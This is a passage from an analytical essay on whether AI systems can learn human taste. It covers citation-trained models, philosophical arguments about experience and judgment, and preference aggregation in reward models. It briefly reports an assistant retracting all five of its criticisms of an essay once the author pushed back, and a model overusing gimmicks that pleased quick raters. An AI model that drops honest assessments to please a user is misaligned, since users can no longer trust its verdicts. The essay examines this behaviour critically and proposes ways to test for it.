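D is the thing she observes, O(t) is her state at time t, B is beauty, and I is interestingness. Beauty rises as the number of bits she needs to store D falls. Suppose a song takes her 1,000 bits to store when she first hears it and 700 after the second hearing. She has saved 300 bits, so the song is interesting. By the tenth hearing she saves nothing more and is bored, although the song is now as beautiful to her as it will ever be. A dark room is boring because she has nothing left to learn about it, and white noise is boring because it contains no regularity.

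On this account, no single ratio of order to complexity is best for everyone. It explains why people who have studied Arnold Schoenberg's twelve-tone music tend to like it more than people who haven't, since they can hear regularities that others miss. But it would be very hard to use to predict anyone's taste. No method can find the shortest description of every set of data, so each person must rely on a limited method of her own. To predict what she will like, we would need to know that method and everything she has seen or heard. Schmidhuber also deliberately left out other sources of pleasure, such as a song's association with a first kiss. He supported the account mostly with examples and suggested experiments that could test it.

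It is much easier to collect people's verdicts and let a system find the regularities in them. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) describe this approach to photographs in *Special and General Computational Aesthetics*. Researchers first chose features by hand, such as colour and texture, and trained programs to weigh them. A large collection of photographs with human ratings appeared in 2012, and by 2014 researchers were training neural networks that find useful features themselves. With these networks, researchers don't have to decide beforehand whether complexity counts for or against a picture, but they still have to choose whose ratings to use, which is Hume's problem of identifying good judges.

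### Training a model on citations

Scientists routinely judge each other's work by citing the papers they build on. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, used these citations to train language models. They define scientific taste as the ability to judge and propose research ideas with the potential for long-term impact, and they appeal to Hume's joint verdict to argue that it is more than personal preference. Their method, reinforcement learning from community feedback (RLCF), resembles RLHF, but the verdicts come from what a community already does rather than from paid annotators.

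The researchers started with 2.1 million papers published through 2024. They paired papers from the same subfield and a similar date, and labelled the one with more citations as the better paper. To avoid near-ties, they kept a pair only if the gap was at least 8 citations and at least 30% of the higher count. A pair with 100 and 80 citations, for example, would be excluded because the gap is only 20% of 100. This left 720,341 pairs, 83% of them from physics.

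They used the pairs to train a model called Scientific Judge. It reads the titles, abstracts and publication dates of two papers, writes out its reasoning, and names the one it expects to have more citations. During training it makes eight attempts at each pair, scoring 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, the model learns nothing from that pair, because no attempt did better than the rest. The citation counts are known, so the researchers could mark answers automatically, as developers do when they train models on mathematics.

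The main test used 1,000 pairs of papers that were not in the training data. The citation gaps were wider than in training, at least 32 citations and at least half the higher count, so these pairs were probably easier than most of the training pairs. Each model was tested on every pair twice, with the order swapped, and got credit only if it was right both times. Random guessing would score about 25%, and always choosing the first paper would score zero.

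The researchers trained eight open models. Qwen3-30B scored highest, rising from 69.7% to 82.7%. They also tested four leading general-purpose models without this training, and the best of them, GPT-5.4, scored 81.6%. The difference is 11 pairs in 1,000, too few to show that the trained model is better. The smallest model improved most, from 5.3% to 61.9%. Its initial score was far below random guessing, which means its answers were inconsistent when the order changed, so part of its gain came from learning to be consistent.

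Tong and colleagues then tested whether the training helped with other papers and other kinds of verdict. The results for Qwen3-30B were as follows:

| What the model had to predict | Pairs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, main test | 1,000 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 904 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Citations, papers from September to December 2025 | 194 | 69.6% | 81.4% |
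| Citations, biology papers | 160 | 65.0% | 70.6% |
| Reviewers' scores at a machine-learning conference | 611 | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention | 599 | 78.1% | 86.3% |

The papers from 2025 are a good test of whether the model can judge new work, since all the training pairs were older. Qwen3-30B might still have seen some of them in its original training text, so the researchers looked separately at papers from September to December, after the model's release, and found about the same improvement.

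The evidence about other fields is weaker. Biology papers came from an archive that the training data did not cover, and the gain was only nine pairs out of 160. The researchers also trained a version of Qwen3-30B on computer science alone. Its score on physics papers rose from 64.4% to 70.9%, while the version trained on all fields reached 81.2%. Some of what makes a paper likely to attract citations therefore seems common to both fields, but it is hard to say how much, because the computer science version was trained on only about a tenth as many pairs.

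A second model, Scientific Thinker, proposes research ideas by reading the title and abstract of a highly cited paper and writing a title and abstract for a follow-up. During training it writes eight proposals for each paper, and a small version of Scientific Judge compares every pair. Each proposal's reward is the share of the other seven that it beats, so one that beats five gets 5/7.

To test the proposals, the researchers asked three leading language models which of two proposals would receive more citations, and took the majority vote. The larger version of Scientific Thinker won against the same model without the training on 81.5% of the first set of papers and 83.0% of papers from later months. A copy trained with a judge that had not learned from citations still won 73.0% of the time on the first set, so most of the improvement there did not depend on learning from citations. Scientific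 Thinker also won 61.0% of the time against GPT-5.2 and 58.5% against GLM-5, but only 43.0% against Gemini 3 Pro.

These results are much weaker evidence about taste than the results for Scientific Judge. No scientists rated the proposals, and nobody carried them out. The three voting models together were right about 84.4% of pairs of real papers, but Scientific Thinker had learned to write whatever another language model predicted would attract citations. The voting models may have favored the same features as that model.

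### What citations measure

Citations are a rough substitute for the joint verdict of Hume's judges. The scientists who cite a paper usually have practice in its field and have compared it with others. But they aren't always free from prejudice, and they may cite a paper because its author is famous, its topic is fashionable or everyone else cites it. They also cite papers they think are wrong. A useful dataset can get thousands of citations even if no one admires the idea behind it.

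Tong and colleagues paired papers by subfield and date so that the model could not simply favour busy fields or older papers, and they did not show it the authors' names. They also ran two other tests. One used 541 pairs in which both papers were linked to the same computer science professor and came from the same subfield and the same three months. The other used 245 pairs of papers on similar topics, found by using a language model to compare titles and abstracts. In both tests, training still improved the two Qwen3 models, by 8.3 to 11.8 percentage points.

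The test with the same professor is a fairly good answer to the worry about author standing. If the model had only learned to recognise the work of famous researchers, training should have helped it little when both papers came from the same professor. A more famous co-author could still give one paper an advantage. The topic test does less to rule out the influence of fashion, because two papers can address the same problem while only one uses a fashionable method. The matches were also fairly loose, with a typical similarity of 0.75, where 1 would be a perfect match.

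Neither test can separate quality from popularity, because the right answer in both is the paper with more citations. Together they show that the model learned something about what attracts citations beyond names and broad topics. To find out whether it also learned about quality, we need a measure of quality other than citations.

The conference reviewers' scores are the best measure available here, because reviewers assess a paper's merits directly, often before it has had time to collect many citations. The model's 88.5% on this test suggests that citations and expert opinion overlap. But the researchers used only submissions from the top and bottom tenth of the scores, so the result shows that the model can tell very good papers from very bad ones. It is weak evidence of how well the model judges close calls, where people most want a judge with taste. The model was also nearly as good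 at predicting online attention, which the researchers say is not a measure of quality. It may well have learned to recognise both good papers and papers that people will talk about.

Timing is also a problem. Tong and colleagues define a paper's impact by all the citations it will ever receive, but they counted citations to the 2025 papers in July 2026, less than 19 months after the oldest appeared. They acknowledge that some important papers attract few citations at first, and a model trained on early counts would learn to underrate them. Hume thought that nothing was more subject to "chance and fashion" than the theories of philosophers and scientists. Aristotle and Descartes had gone out of favour, while people still admired Virgil. He trusted admiration only when it had outlasted the author's friends and enemies, and no one can apply that test to a 2025 paper for several decades.

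## The argument that judging well requires a human life

Scientific Judge, the model that Tong and colleagues trained on citations, has never run an experiment or spent a year on an idea that failed. Many people feel that such a judge lacks something, however often it is right, but they disagree about what. Some hold that a person must see a painting for herself before she can judge it. Others hold that taste and manners come from having a body, growing up among particular people and belonging to a group. A third view is that a verdict counts only if it comes from someone who has to live with the result. Writers often merge these claims, but they have different consequences for machines. A claim may imply that a model will get verdicts wrong, which researchers can test, or only that a model that gets them right still isn't judging.

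Taste became a fashionable subject in the technology industry as AI took over more of the work of making things. Celine Nguyen (2026), in the *Asterisk* magazine essay *Why We Like Things*, quotes the investor Paul Graham predicting that taste will matter more "when anyone can make anything", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, calling it "a new core skill". By August, the programmer Christine Lemmer-Webber (2026) was complaining in her own blog post, *But where does taste come from?*, that there were already "a billion" blog posts about taste.

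Some critics distrust the industry's motives. The literary scholar Leif Weatherby told Nguyen that the talk of taste reflects anxiety among industry leaders, whose products are making other skills worth less. In It's Her Factory's *Aesthetic Taste in the AI era*, Robin James argues that Kant's judge of beauty claimed to speak for everyone, but that "everyone" in practice left out white women, workers and people who were not white. In her view, the executives who now praise taste have dropped that claim but kept the judge's authority. Such motives may explain why the idea that taste is uniquely human is popular, but the idea could still be true.

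### Meeting the object for oneself

In 1980 the British philosopher Richard Wollheim proposed the acquaintance principle, which holds that judgements of aesthetic value "must be based on first-hand experience of their objects" and that people can pass them on to one another only "within very narrow limits". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Testimony* (2024) describes the debate that followed between pessimists, who say we cannot properly form a judgement of beauty on someone else's word, and optimists, who say we often can.

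The pessimists' best evidence is that it seems odd to adopt an aesthetic judgment on someone else's word. Suppose the editor of a film magazine tells Evelyn that *Citizen Kane* is one of the greatest films ever made. It would be strange for her to become confident that it is excellent just because he said so, although she could take his word for the capital of Portugal. If she says that Picasso's *Guernica* is harrowing and then adds that she has never seen it, her claim seems even odder.

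Optimists reply that people rely on such testimony all the time, as when they spend money and time on films their friends have praised or believe reports that lost works of art were beautiful. The philosopher Aaron Meskin attributes the remaining reluctance to unreliable witnesses. He argues that people who talk about art are more likely to be showing off or out of their depth than people who talk about capital cities. If he is right, testimony about beauty needs no special rule, but anyone who trains a model on people's verdicts should worry about how many of those verdicts are sincere.

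Taken literally, the principle is too strict. Hopkins (2006), in *How to Form Aesthetic Belief*, points out that we take ourselves to know that many buildings are beautiful after seeing only pictures of them. We also choose clothes and decorate rooms by imagining how things will look together. He therefore loosens the principle so that a person may see the object, see a picture of it or imagine it, as long as she grasps in that experience that her belief is true. Conceptual art is another disputed case, because a description of the idea may seem to be enough to judge the work. Sauchelli (2023), in *In Defence of the Acquaintance Principle in Aesthetics*, argues that such works do not refute the principle.

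Hopkins also noticed that the principle could mean two things. It could limit which sources give us knowledge, so that Evelyn cannot know the film is great until she watches it. Or it could limit which sources we may use, so that the editor's word makes the knowledge available to her but she still ought not to form her opinion that way. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen has suggested a reason for the second rule. He argues that when we engage with art, we mainly value the activity of judging rather than getting the judgement right, so relying on a critic is like a marathon runner taking a taxi to the finish line.

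A verdict reached without first-hand experience can still be correct. If the acquaintance principle is a rule about which sources to use, it doesn't limit how accurately a machine could match people's verdicts. If it is a rule about knowledge, a machine that has never seen a vase doesn't know that the vase is delicate, but it may still correctly call it delicate, as Sibley's man without taste often did.

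If the principle is right that no description settles whether a vase is delicate, a model that receives only a description should judge this less well than one that receives a photograph. Many current models accept photographs, and Hopkins's version of the principle allows pictures. Whether these models grasp anything "in experience" depends on whether they have experiences, and a high score cannot settle that.

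The principle has little force for social acceptability. A newcomer to classical concerts can learn from a friend that the audience doesn't clap between movements, without first sitting through the embarrassed silence when someone does.

### Taste as the product of an upbringing

The sociologist Pierre Bourdieu argued in *Distinction* (1979), a study of taste in France, that social class shapes what people like. He called the mechanism *habitus*, the lasting dispositions that people absorb from the circumstances they grow up in. It affects how they stand, eat and speak as well as which music they enjoy. A woman who grew up in a house full of paintings talks about them with an ease that someone who studied them at university may never acquire. Since nobody taught her this ease, it looks like a natural gift, and it helps her get on with others who have it.

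A machine has no childhood, body or class, so it cannot acquire a habitus in Bourdieu's sense. But if class shapes taste as strongly as he thought, taste should be fairly easy to predict from outside. In *Taste games*, dynomight makes this point by listing camping, dubstep, chain restaurants and installation art, among other things. Readers who know roughly what sort of person dynomight is could probably guess which ones dynomight likes. Even if a person takes twenty years to acquire a taste, a machine may be able to learn the resulting pattern from examples.

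Nguyen finds Bourdieu's account "oppressively jaded" because it leaves out the personal side of taste. She orders cardamom pastries in cafés because she once lived with a girlfriend who grew up speaking Swedish and baked them on Saturday mornings. As a teenager she scrolled through thousands of posters, magazine scans and websites, and later she got feedback from teachers and colleagues, which she says sounds a lot like the way developers train a model. But she thinks people learn from far less material than models do, choose it more selectively and draw on things that seem irrelevant. While designing business software, for example, she kept looking at Belgian fashion from the 1990s.

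As evidence, she says she prefers Lydia Davis's short stories to anything by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, even though the company's settlement with authors covered at least 482,460 books. This comparison is about writing, which is harder than judging. A model might choose the Davis story as the better one every time and still be unable to write it. Her memories explain why she likes cardamom, but a café owner who had served her for a month could predict her order without knowing about the girlfriend.

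The British sociologist Harry Collins's version of the argument makes a clearer prediction. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), he split Polanyi's example of riding a bicycle into two skills. Balancing depends on the body, and engineers can build a machine that does it. Riding in traffic also requires knowing what a driver's glance means and how far a rider can push in before other people object. These conventions vary between cities and change over time. Collins called this collective tacit knowledge. Knowing when to laugh at a funeral is another example. He held that such knowledge belongs to a society, and that individuals can acquire it only by taking part in that society's life.

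If Collins is right, a system outside the society should get verdicts wrong, especially after customs change. Some of his own work suggests that the body matters less than Dreyfus thought. Collins discussed Madeleine, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks. She had been blind from birth and could not use her hands, but she had learned about the world largely from books people read to her, and she spoke about it fluently. Collins also spent years talking with physicists who study gravitational waves, without doing any of their research. In 2006, he and a physicist answered the same questions about the field, and nine researchers tried to identify the physicist from the answers. Seven were unsure and two picked Collins.

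A person can apparently learn to talk like an insider by talking with insiders, but whether reading what insiders wrote is enough is less clear. Models, which have no upbringing, came closer to Americans' average ratings of everyday behaviour than individual Americans typically did, but that survey covered familiar situations at a single point in time. Collins's prediction is about keeping up with a society as it changes, so a better test would use a custom that has shifted since the model's training ended.

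The blogger Scott Alexander thinks that much of taste is keeping up with fashion. His Astral Codex Ten post *Friendly And Hostile Analogies For Taste* observes that sophisticated people admired ornate Beaux-Arts architecture in 1930 and would have laughed at anyone who built that way in 1950. He argues that human nature doesn't change that fast, but fashion does. He compares taste to a priesthood with complicated purity rules and to the finer points of grammar. Insiders really do wince when someone breaks a rule, but only because they were trained to.

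This analogy weakens the idea that living a human life shows people what is really good. It also suggests that machines could learn taste, since language models learned grammar from text without being mocked for mistakes. But if taste is mostly fashion, Collins's worry becomes more serious, because a model trained on judgments from 1930 would be badly wrong about what people liked in 1950.

### How much of a life gets into text

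People have written extensively about their experiences, including first kisses and funerals. A model trained on this writing has no experiences of its own, but it has access to a record of other people's. In *Language models and the ineffable*, the cognitive scientist Sean Trott writes that he once expected reasoning about the physical and social world to require experience of it, and that the performance of models trained only on text surprised him. He now argues that if a task can be written as questions and answers, a system could in principle learn to solve it from text alone, in the worst case by memorising the answers.

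A written test therefore cannot prove that lived experience is necessary. But Trott's argument doesn't show that any actual model will learn the task, just as nobody could necessarily work out Turing's program for sixteen-figure numbers from its replies merely because the program existed.

Hicke, Hamilton and Mimno (2025), in *The Zero Body Problem*, looked at whether language models' lack of a body shows in their writing. They compared stories that people had posted for 1,000 prompts on an online forum, one story per prompt, with stories that 19 language models wrote for the same prompts. They scored each story on twelve scales. Eleven measure how strongly its words evoke a sense or a part of the body, such as sight, smell, feelings inside the body or hand movements, and the twelfth measures how concrete the words are. The scores are based on earlier studies in which people rated tens of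 thousands of words, and rarer words count for more.

Every model differed from the human writers on at least ten of the twelve scales, though the differences were fairly small. Google's Gemini models used more sensory language than people on most scales, while most models from the Llama, OLMo, Phi and Qwen families used less. If the lack of a body were the main cause, we would expect the models to differ from people in the same direction. None of these models has a body, so something else must explain why the families differ.

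The researchers considered whether models simply fail to pick up sensory language from text. They ran human-written stories through five small or older models and tried to predict the stories' sensory scores from the models' internal activity. The best predictions accounted for about 85% of the variation in concreteness, between 30% and 60% for most of the senses, and at most 17% for words about the torso. The models' internal activity therefore reflected much of the sensory language in a story, although this may only mean that the models had learned which words usually go together.

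A second possible cause is preference-based training. Hicke and colleagues examined 44,848 pairs of chatbot answers from a widely used collection of human preferences that Anthropic published. The answers annotators rejected contained more sensory language than the ones they preferred on eight of the twelve scales, including sight, touch and smell. The preferred answers contained more on two scales, the mouth and feelings inside the body, and hearing and taste showed no clear difference. Most of the models that used less sensory language than people fell furthest short on the kinds that annotators seemed to dislike most.

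This suggests, but does not establish, that some models learned to avoid sensory language from annotators' verdicts and not because they lack a body. Each comparison rests on just twelve scales, and the researchers mostly did not know which models had trained on this collection. The Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. The annotators were choosing between replies in a conversation, where vivid description may be distracting, and not between stories. All the models came out by early 2025. More sensory language also doesn't necessarily make a story better.

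A written record also leaves out whatever people find hard to put into words. Trott mentions faces, which nearly everyone can recognise but few can describe, and severe pain, which can leave a person unable to speak. The gaps depend partly on the language. English speakers agree less about what to call a smell than a colour, but speakers of Jahai, a language of hunter-gatherers, name smells as consistently as colours. People's judgements can fill some of these gaps. Someone who cannot describe his sister's face can still say which of two portraits looks more like her. Developers can also ask people who have been seriously ill to judge answers about illness.

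### Having to live with the verdict

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote one of the first chatbots in the 1960s. It imitated a psychotherapist, and the way people confided in it alarmed him. John McCarthy had asked what a judge knows that we cannot tell a computer, and thought the answer was "nothing". In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum replied that a computer might well reach correct decisions in some cases, but on a basis that no human being should be willing to accept. He concluded that there are tasks we ought not to give computers, even if they can do them.

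He argued that a machine could judge a case correctly and still lack the standing to sentence someone. This is persuasive for courts, where a defendant can reasonably want a judge who knows what it is to be afraid or ashamed, but less so for concert posters, because nobody has a right to have their poster judged by a person.

The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith made a similar distinction in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He called what computers do "reckoning" and reserved "judgement" for thought that is committed to the world and takes responsibility for what follows. A host who tells a cruel joke at dinner sees a guest go quiet and may lie awake afterwards, while a model has nothing to lose whether it rates the same joke correctly or not. Smith argued that current machines do not care whether their picture of the world is true, but he did not claim that machines could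 never judge.

Caring might also affect accuracy. In the earlier example of the burned-down concert hall, a designer who will have to face the bereaved families has a strong reason to check the news before the poster goes up. A model without such a reason may not check unless asked. Developers could reward a system for checking, but it is an open question how well that would replace the designer's dread of getting it wrong.

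The essayist Alberto Romero argued late in 2026, in his newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, that good taste consists mostly of finding things intolerable. Tolstoy felt "an irresistible repulsion and tedium" when he read Shakespeare, and Vladimir Nabokov sneered at Hemingway, Faulkner and Dostoevsky. Such people disagree about almost everything, but none of them would change a verdict to please a reader. A company that sells an assistant to everyone can't make it this intolerant, because sooner or later it would insult each customer's favourite film. Romero showed his essay to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which found five flaws in it and withdrew all five when he argued back.

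One conversation is weak evidence, particularly since Romero's replies may have been good ones. But researchers could easily test his claim by asking an assistant for a verdict, objecting without giving a reason, and counting how often it changes its mind. An assistant that often did so would fail to match a critic whose verdicts stay the same whoever is asking. That would show a problem with how the assistant responds to objections, but not necessarily with what it has learned about taste. A reward model that scores only the poster gives the same score whether or not the designer is upset. Romero himself says that AI is not intrinsically incapable of taste, and that companies choose agreeableness because it sells. One of his readers replied that he had in effect explained how to give AI taste.

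Refusing to change one's mind isn't enough for good taste either. Hume thought a critic must admit his mistake when a rule he already accepts counts against his verdict. Nguyen prefers the political philosopher Hannah Arendt's reading of Kant, in which a person who calls something beautiful imagines how others would respond and then tries to "woo the consent of everyone else". That person can lose the argument and change her mind, as long as something persuaded her. Nguyen thinks we refine our tastes by explaining them to each other in this way. An assistant doesn't take part in such an exchange if it concedes every point, or if it never changes its mind, as Romero's ideal would require.

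Alexander doubts that a judge's involvement improves her verdicts. As a boy, he imagined that restaurant critics ate blindfolded, not knowing who had cooked the food, and he was disappointed to find them writing about the decor and the chef's childhood. In Astral Codex Ten's *Contra Everyone On Taste*, he imagines someone who is awed by a statue and then reads that it was mass-produced around 1995. If the awe was real, he sees no reason to take it back. By this standard, a machine that knows nothing about the chef might be a fairer judge of the food. But the standard suits only part of what people value. Alexander's own list of things that people call taste includes a work's power to change the person who meets it, which a blind test of a single mouthful would miss.

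It would also miss what happens when people live with something for a long time. In Astral Codex Ten's *Nostalgebraist's Hydrogen Jukeboxes*, Alexander discusses another blogger's analysis of fiction by R1, an AI model from early 2025. The stories are full of showy phrases that join something abstract to something physical, such as a jar of laughter that shatters on the floor. One such phrase sounds literary, but readers soon find them grating when they appear every few sentences. Alexander defines bad taste as the overuse of cheap tricks that impress people who haven't seen them often. He suspects that R1 learned its tricks from quick ratings by people with little training.

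He is not sure it is an improvement to stop enjoying gimmicks. His small daughter gets more joy from a song called "Choo Choo Train" than he can remember getting from anything. Even so, his explanation gives researchers a way to test the appeal to human life. An annotator who compares two stories once doesn't have time to tire of either. If she read a hundred stories by the same model, she might judge the last very differently from the first, and a model trained only on first impressions would not have learned to predict her later judgment.

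## The argument that there is no single judgement to capture

The arguments so far have concerned what a judge needs to reach the right verdict. A fourth argument is that even a very capable machine may have no single right verdict to find, because people disagree with each other, change their minds, and sometimes have no preference until somebody asks for one. For example, a reader may enjoy a model's first story but be tired of its hundredth, even though the writing is much the same. A developer who wants to train a model on that reader's taste has to choose between the two verdicts, and another reader may disagree with both.

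### Disagreement in which nobody is wrong

*The Semantic Significance of Faultless Disagreement* starts with an example in which Bob says aubergines are tasty and Margaret says they are not. They seem to disagree, yet neither seems to have made a mistake. Wright (2021), in *Alethic pluralism, deflationism, and faultless disagreement*, counts the possibility of such cases among the most important everyday reasons for doubting that taste and comedy are objective. Barry Smith, in *Relativism, Disagreement and Predicates of Personal Taste*, discusses disputes about what is morally acceptable alongside those about what is delicious or funny, so the problem may extend to social acceptability.

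It is hard to explain how such a disagreement could be faultless. If aubergines are tasty, Margaret is mistaken, and if they are not, Bob is. Kölbel's *Faultless disagreement* presents a simple argument that faultless disagreement is impossible, then rejects one of its premises and defends a form of relativism, the view that a claim about taste is true or false only relative to someone's perspective. Contextualists say Bob means that aubergines are tasty to him. Neither of them is then mistaken, but they no longer disagree, since Margaret never denied that Bob likes aubergines. Realists hold that there is a fact about which of them is right. A person can be wrong without having judged carelessly, though, and Schafer (2011), in *Faultless Disagreement and Aesthetic Realism*, argues that realism is compatible with the kind of faultless disagreement we find in matters of taste.

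Relativists and contextualists think the question "Are aubergines tasty?" is incomplete until we say whose perspective counts. A system could still learn to answer it, but it would need to know about the person as well as the food. Realists think there is one right answer, and that Bob and Margaret have given conflicting evidence about it. An ordinary reward model fits the realist view, because it gives each answer one score and treats disagreement as noise.

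### When majorities go in a circle

A developer with no interest in this debate might simply side with the majority. Suppose three judges rank three poster designs. The first ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) uses the same three rankings to show how majorities can contradict each other:

| Choice | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Majority |
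|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | A | B | A | A, by 2 to 1 |
| B or C | B | B | C | B, by 2 to 1 |
| C or A | A | C | C | C, by 2 to 1 |

Each of the three judges ranks the designs consistently, but the majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. This is called a Condorcet cycle. Whichever design wins, two of the three judges would have preferred the same alternative.

No set of single scores can reproduce these majorities. If A scores higher than B and B higher than C, then A must score higher than C, but the majority prefers C to A. The Bradley–Terry formula, which turns differences between scores into win rates, can't reproduce them either. In the exact test given by *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026), the logarithms of the odds must add up to zero around every cycle. Here the odds are 2 to 1 at each step, so each logarithm is about 0.69 and the total is about 2.08.

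Fitting the formula to the votes anyway gives all three designs equal scores. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that when each answer can have any score, the formula ranks answers by their average win rate against the others. Each design wins one contest with two-thirds of the votes and loses the other with one-third, so its average is one-half. The fitted model therefore predicts an even split in every contest, although the actual split is always 2 to 1.

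The judgements can still be computed, even though the attempt to give each design a single score has failed. The table contains nine verdicts, and a clerk could look up any judge's verdict on any pair. A machine could also correctly calculate that two-thirds of the judges prefer A to B.

A single score can also mislead when there is no cycle. Suppose three of five judges rank a bold poster first, a safe one second and a dull one third, while the other two rank the safe one first, the dull one second and the bold one last. The bold poster beats each of the others 3 to 2, so its average win rate is 60%. The safe poster loses to the bold one but beats the dull one 5 to 0, so it averages 70% and gets the highest score. Halpern and colleagues mention the classic criticism that this way of counting can favour bland answers over distinctive ones.

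The result also depends on which other posters are being compared. If the designer of the bold poster submits a slightly worse copy, which everyone ranks just below the original, the bold poster's average rises to 73% and the safe one's falls to 60%. The bold poster now gets the top score, although everyone still ranks the original three in the same order as before. A chatbot can easily produce many near-copies of an answer, so Halpern and colleagues treat this as a practical problem for reward models.

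### How common cycles are

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, proved that scores can match the majority's preferences only if those preferences contain no cycle. They also studied a model in which each person builds a ranking by drawing answers one at a time, with better answers more likely to come out early. In this model, with three or more people, a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of answers grows.

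A cycle among a few mediocre answers does little harm. More worryingly, a clear winner, an answer that a majority prefers to each of the others, also becomes unlikely as the number of answers grows. With three people, having a hundred times as many answers makes a clear winner roughly ten times less likely. But real people may agree more than this model assumes.

*TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) counted cycles in the choices of ten professional graphic designers. Two groups of five compared images that four AI systems had made for the same request, such as a flyer, a logo or a poster. They judged the images on nine criteria, including typography and colour harmony, for 80 requests each. Depending on the criterion, the majority's choices formed a cycle for between 6% and 15% of requests, compared with about 21% for random rankings. The same measure gave 11% for people's rankings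 of sushi and 15% for their ratings of films.

The researchers conclude that the designers share a weak common ranking, partly obscured by individual differences, and do not belong to separate factions. The cycles support only part of this conclusion. If three designers always ranked the images one way and the other two ranked them in reverse, the majority would always follow the three and no cycle would appear. A low rate of cycles is therefore evidence against several factions that rank the images in different orders, but not against two opposed camps. Zhu and colleagues also compared the designers two at a time, and found one in each group who tended to disagree most with the others. This pattern looks more like an outlier than two camps, though five people are too few to be sure.

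Cycles can also arise when one person judges by several criteria. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) counted measures such as accuracy and speed as votes on which language model was better, and found at least one cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects of a well-known test. The search covered many combinations of measures, which made a cycle easier to find. Still, a designer who cares about layout, colour and lettering could prefer poster A to B, B to C, and C to A if she chose whichever poster was better on two of the three.

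### Alternatives to a single score

A developer could train a separate score for each person. Three sets of scores would reproduce all nine verdicts in the example, because each judge is consistent. But each person must supply enough verdicts to learn from. If everyone compares only one pair, the developer cannot tell an indifferent population from a firmly divided one. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person can be enough to tell them apart, given some further assumptions.

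Scores for groups need less data from each person, but someone first has to identify the groups. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that choices between pairs of answers do not in general reveal hidden types of annotator, and that developers need rankings of three or more answers to find them. Even with personal or group scores, someone still has to decide whose scores should count for anything people share, such as a concert hall's only poster.

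Another option is to predict how people's verdicts divide, for example that 67% would choose A over B. This keeps the disagreement visible, but training a model to do it well requires many people's verdicts on the same items, and most datasets have only one per item. The prediction also doesn't determine what to produce. A designer who learns that a poster will delight 60% of people and annoy the rest still has to decide whether to print it.

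A third approach models pairs directly. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes models that represent each answer by a list of numbers and calculate a result for each pair. The result changes sign when the two answers swap places. This allows a cycle. If designs A, B and C sit at 12, 4 and 8 o'clock on a clock face, and each beats the next one clockwise, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

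Such a model has more to learn, since there are far more pairs of posters than posters. It also provides no highest score to train a chatbot towards. A method called Nash learning from human feedback trains a chatbot to give answers that do as well as possible against any rival's. In the three-judge example, the chatbot would produce each design a third of the time. In the five-judge example, it would always choose the bold poster, which beats both others. Mixing answers suits a chatbot with millions of users better than a hall that needs one poster.

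### Preferences that form when somebody asks

All these remedies assume that a verdict reports a preference the person already has. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should check this before deciding how to combine verdicts. It draws on decades of research into surveys. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that when people answered the same political question months apart, their answers were often so weakly related that many respondents seemed to have had no opinion.

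Ghafouri and colleagues place verdicts on a scale from non-attitudes, through constructed preferences, to genuine preferences. Non-attitudes are answers that people give only because somebody asked. People put together constructed preferences on the spot from whatever seems important at that moment. Genuine preferences stay much the same over time and across wordings, and they predict what people do. The researchers put mistakes about the task, such as rating an answer without reading it, in a separate category.

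One proposal for placing a verdict on this scale is to ask the same question again later, reword it, show the two answers in the opposite order, and check whether the person's views on related questions are consistent. But two annotators can pass all these tests while judging different things, for example if one always takes "helpful" to mean informative and the other always takes it to mean comforting.

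The researchers looked for unstable judgements in PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of chatbot answers. They found 44 cases in which someone had given identical exchanges ratings that differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One person rated a chatbot's friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. The researchers classified 25 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as mistakes about the task and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference.

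The researchers selected cases where ratings had changed, so these numbers don't measure how common non-attitudes are. The classification also depends on the researchers' view of what a person could plausibly care about. Someone who has no idea what number to give a greeting might still reliably prefer it to an insult, so people who have no real attitude when rating something may still have one when comparing it with something else.

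A second dataset, PluriHarms, contains 100 people's ratings of how harmful various requests to a chatbot are. Ghafouri and colleagues picked three pairs of requests they considered equivalent in meaning. About 17% of the time, the same person rated the two versions more than 30 points apart. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

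In the paper, removing inconsistent annotators flipped the majority's verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests. The researchers grouped requests into themes such as self-harm and privacy, then measured each annotator's inconsistency by how much her ratings varied within a theme compared with random selections of her ratings. The more consistent half of the annotators rated requests about 13 points more harmful on average than the other half.

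This measure may count discernment as inconsistency. A person who rates a mild request about self-harm 40 and a graphic one 100 varies more than a person who rates both 100, but she may be the better judge. The researchers also simulated panels of five annotators. When all five came from the steadier half, the majority verdict on 17 requests differed from that of panels drawn from everyone. When all five came from the less steady half, it differed on 11. So the labels depend on who is on the panel, but the study doesn't show that the steadier annotators' labels are better. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether filtering improves a reward model.

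Non-attitudes and constructed preferences cause different problems for a machine. If a person's rating of a greeting is arbitrary, a machine can learn at most how widely such ratings vary. A machine may predict a constructed preference quite well if it is given the wording of the question and what the person has just been thinking about. But it would learn how she responds to that question on that occasion, which may not be how she would feel about the poster on her wall.

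### Changing the question changes the verdict

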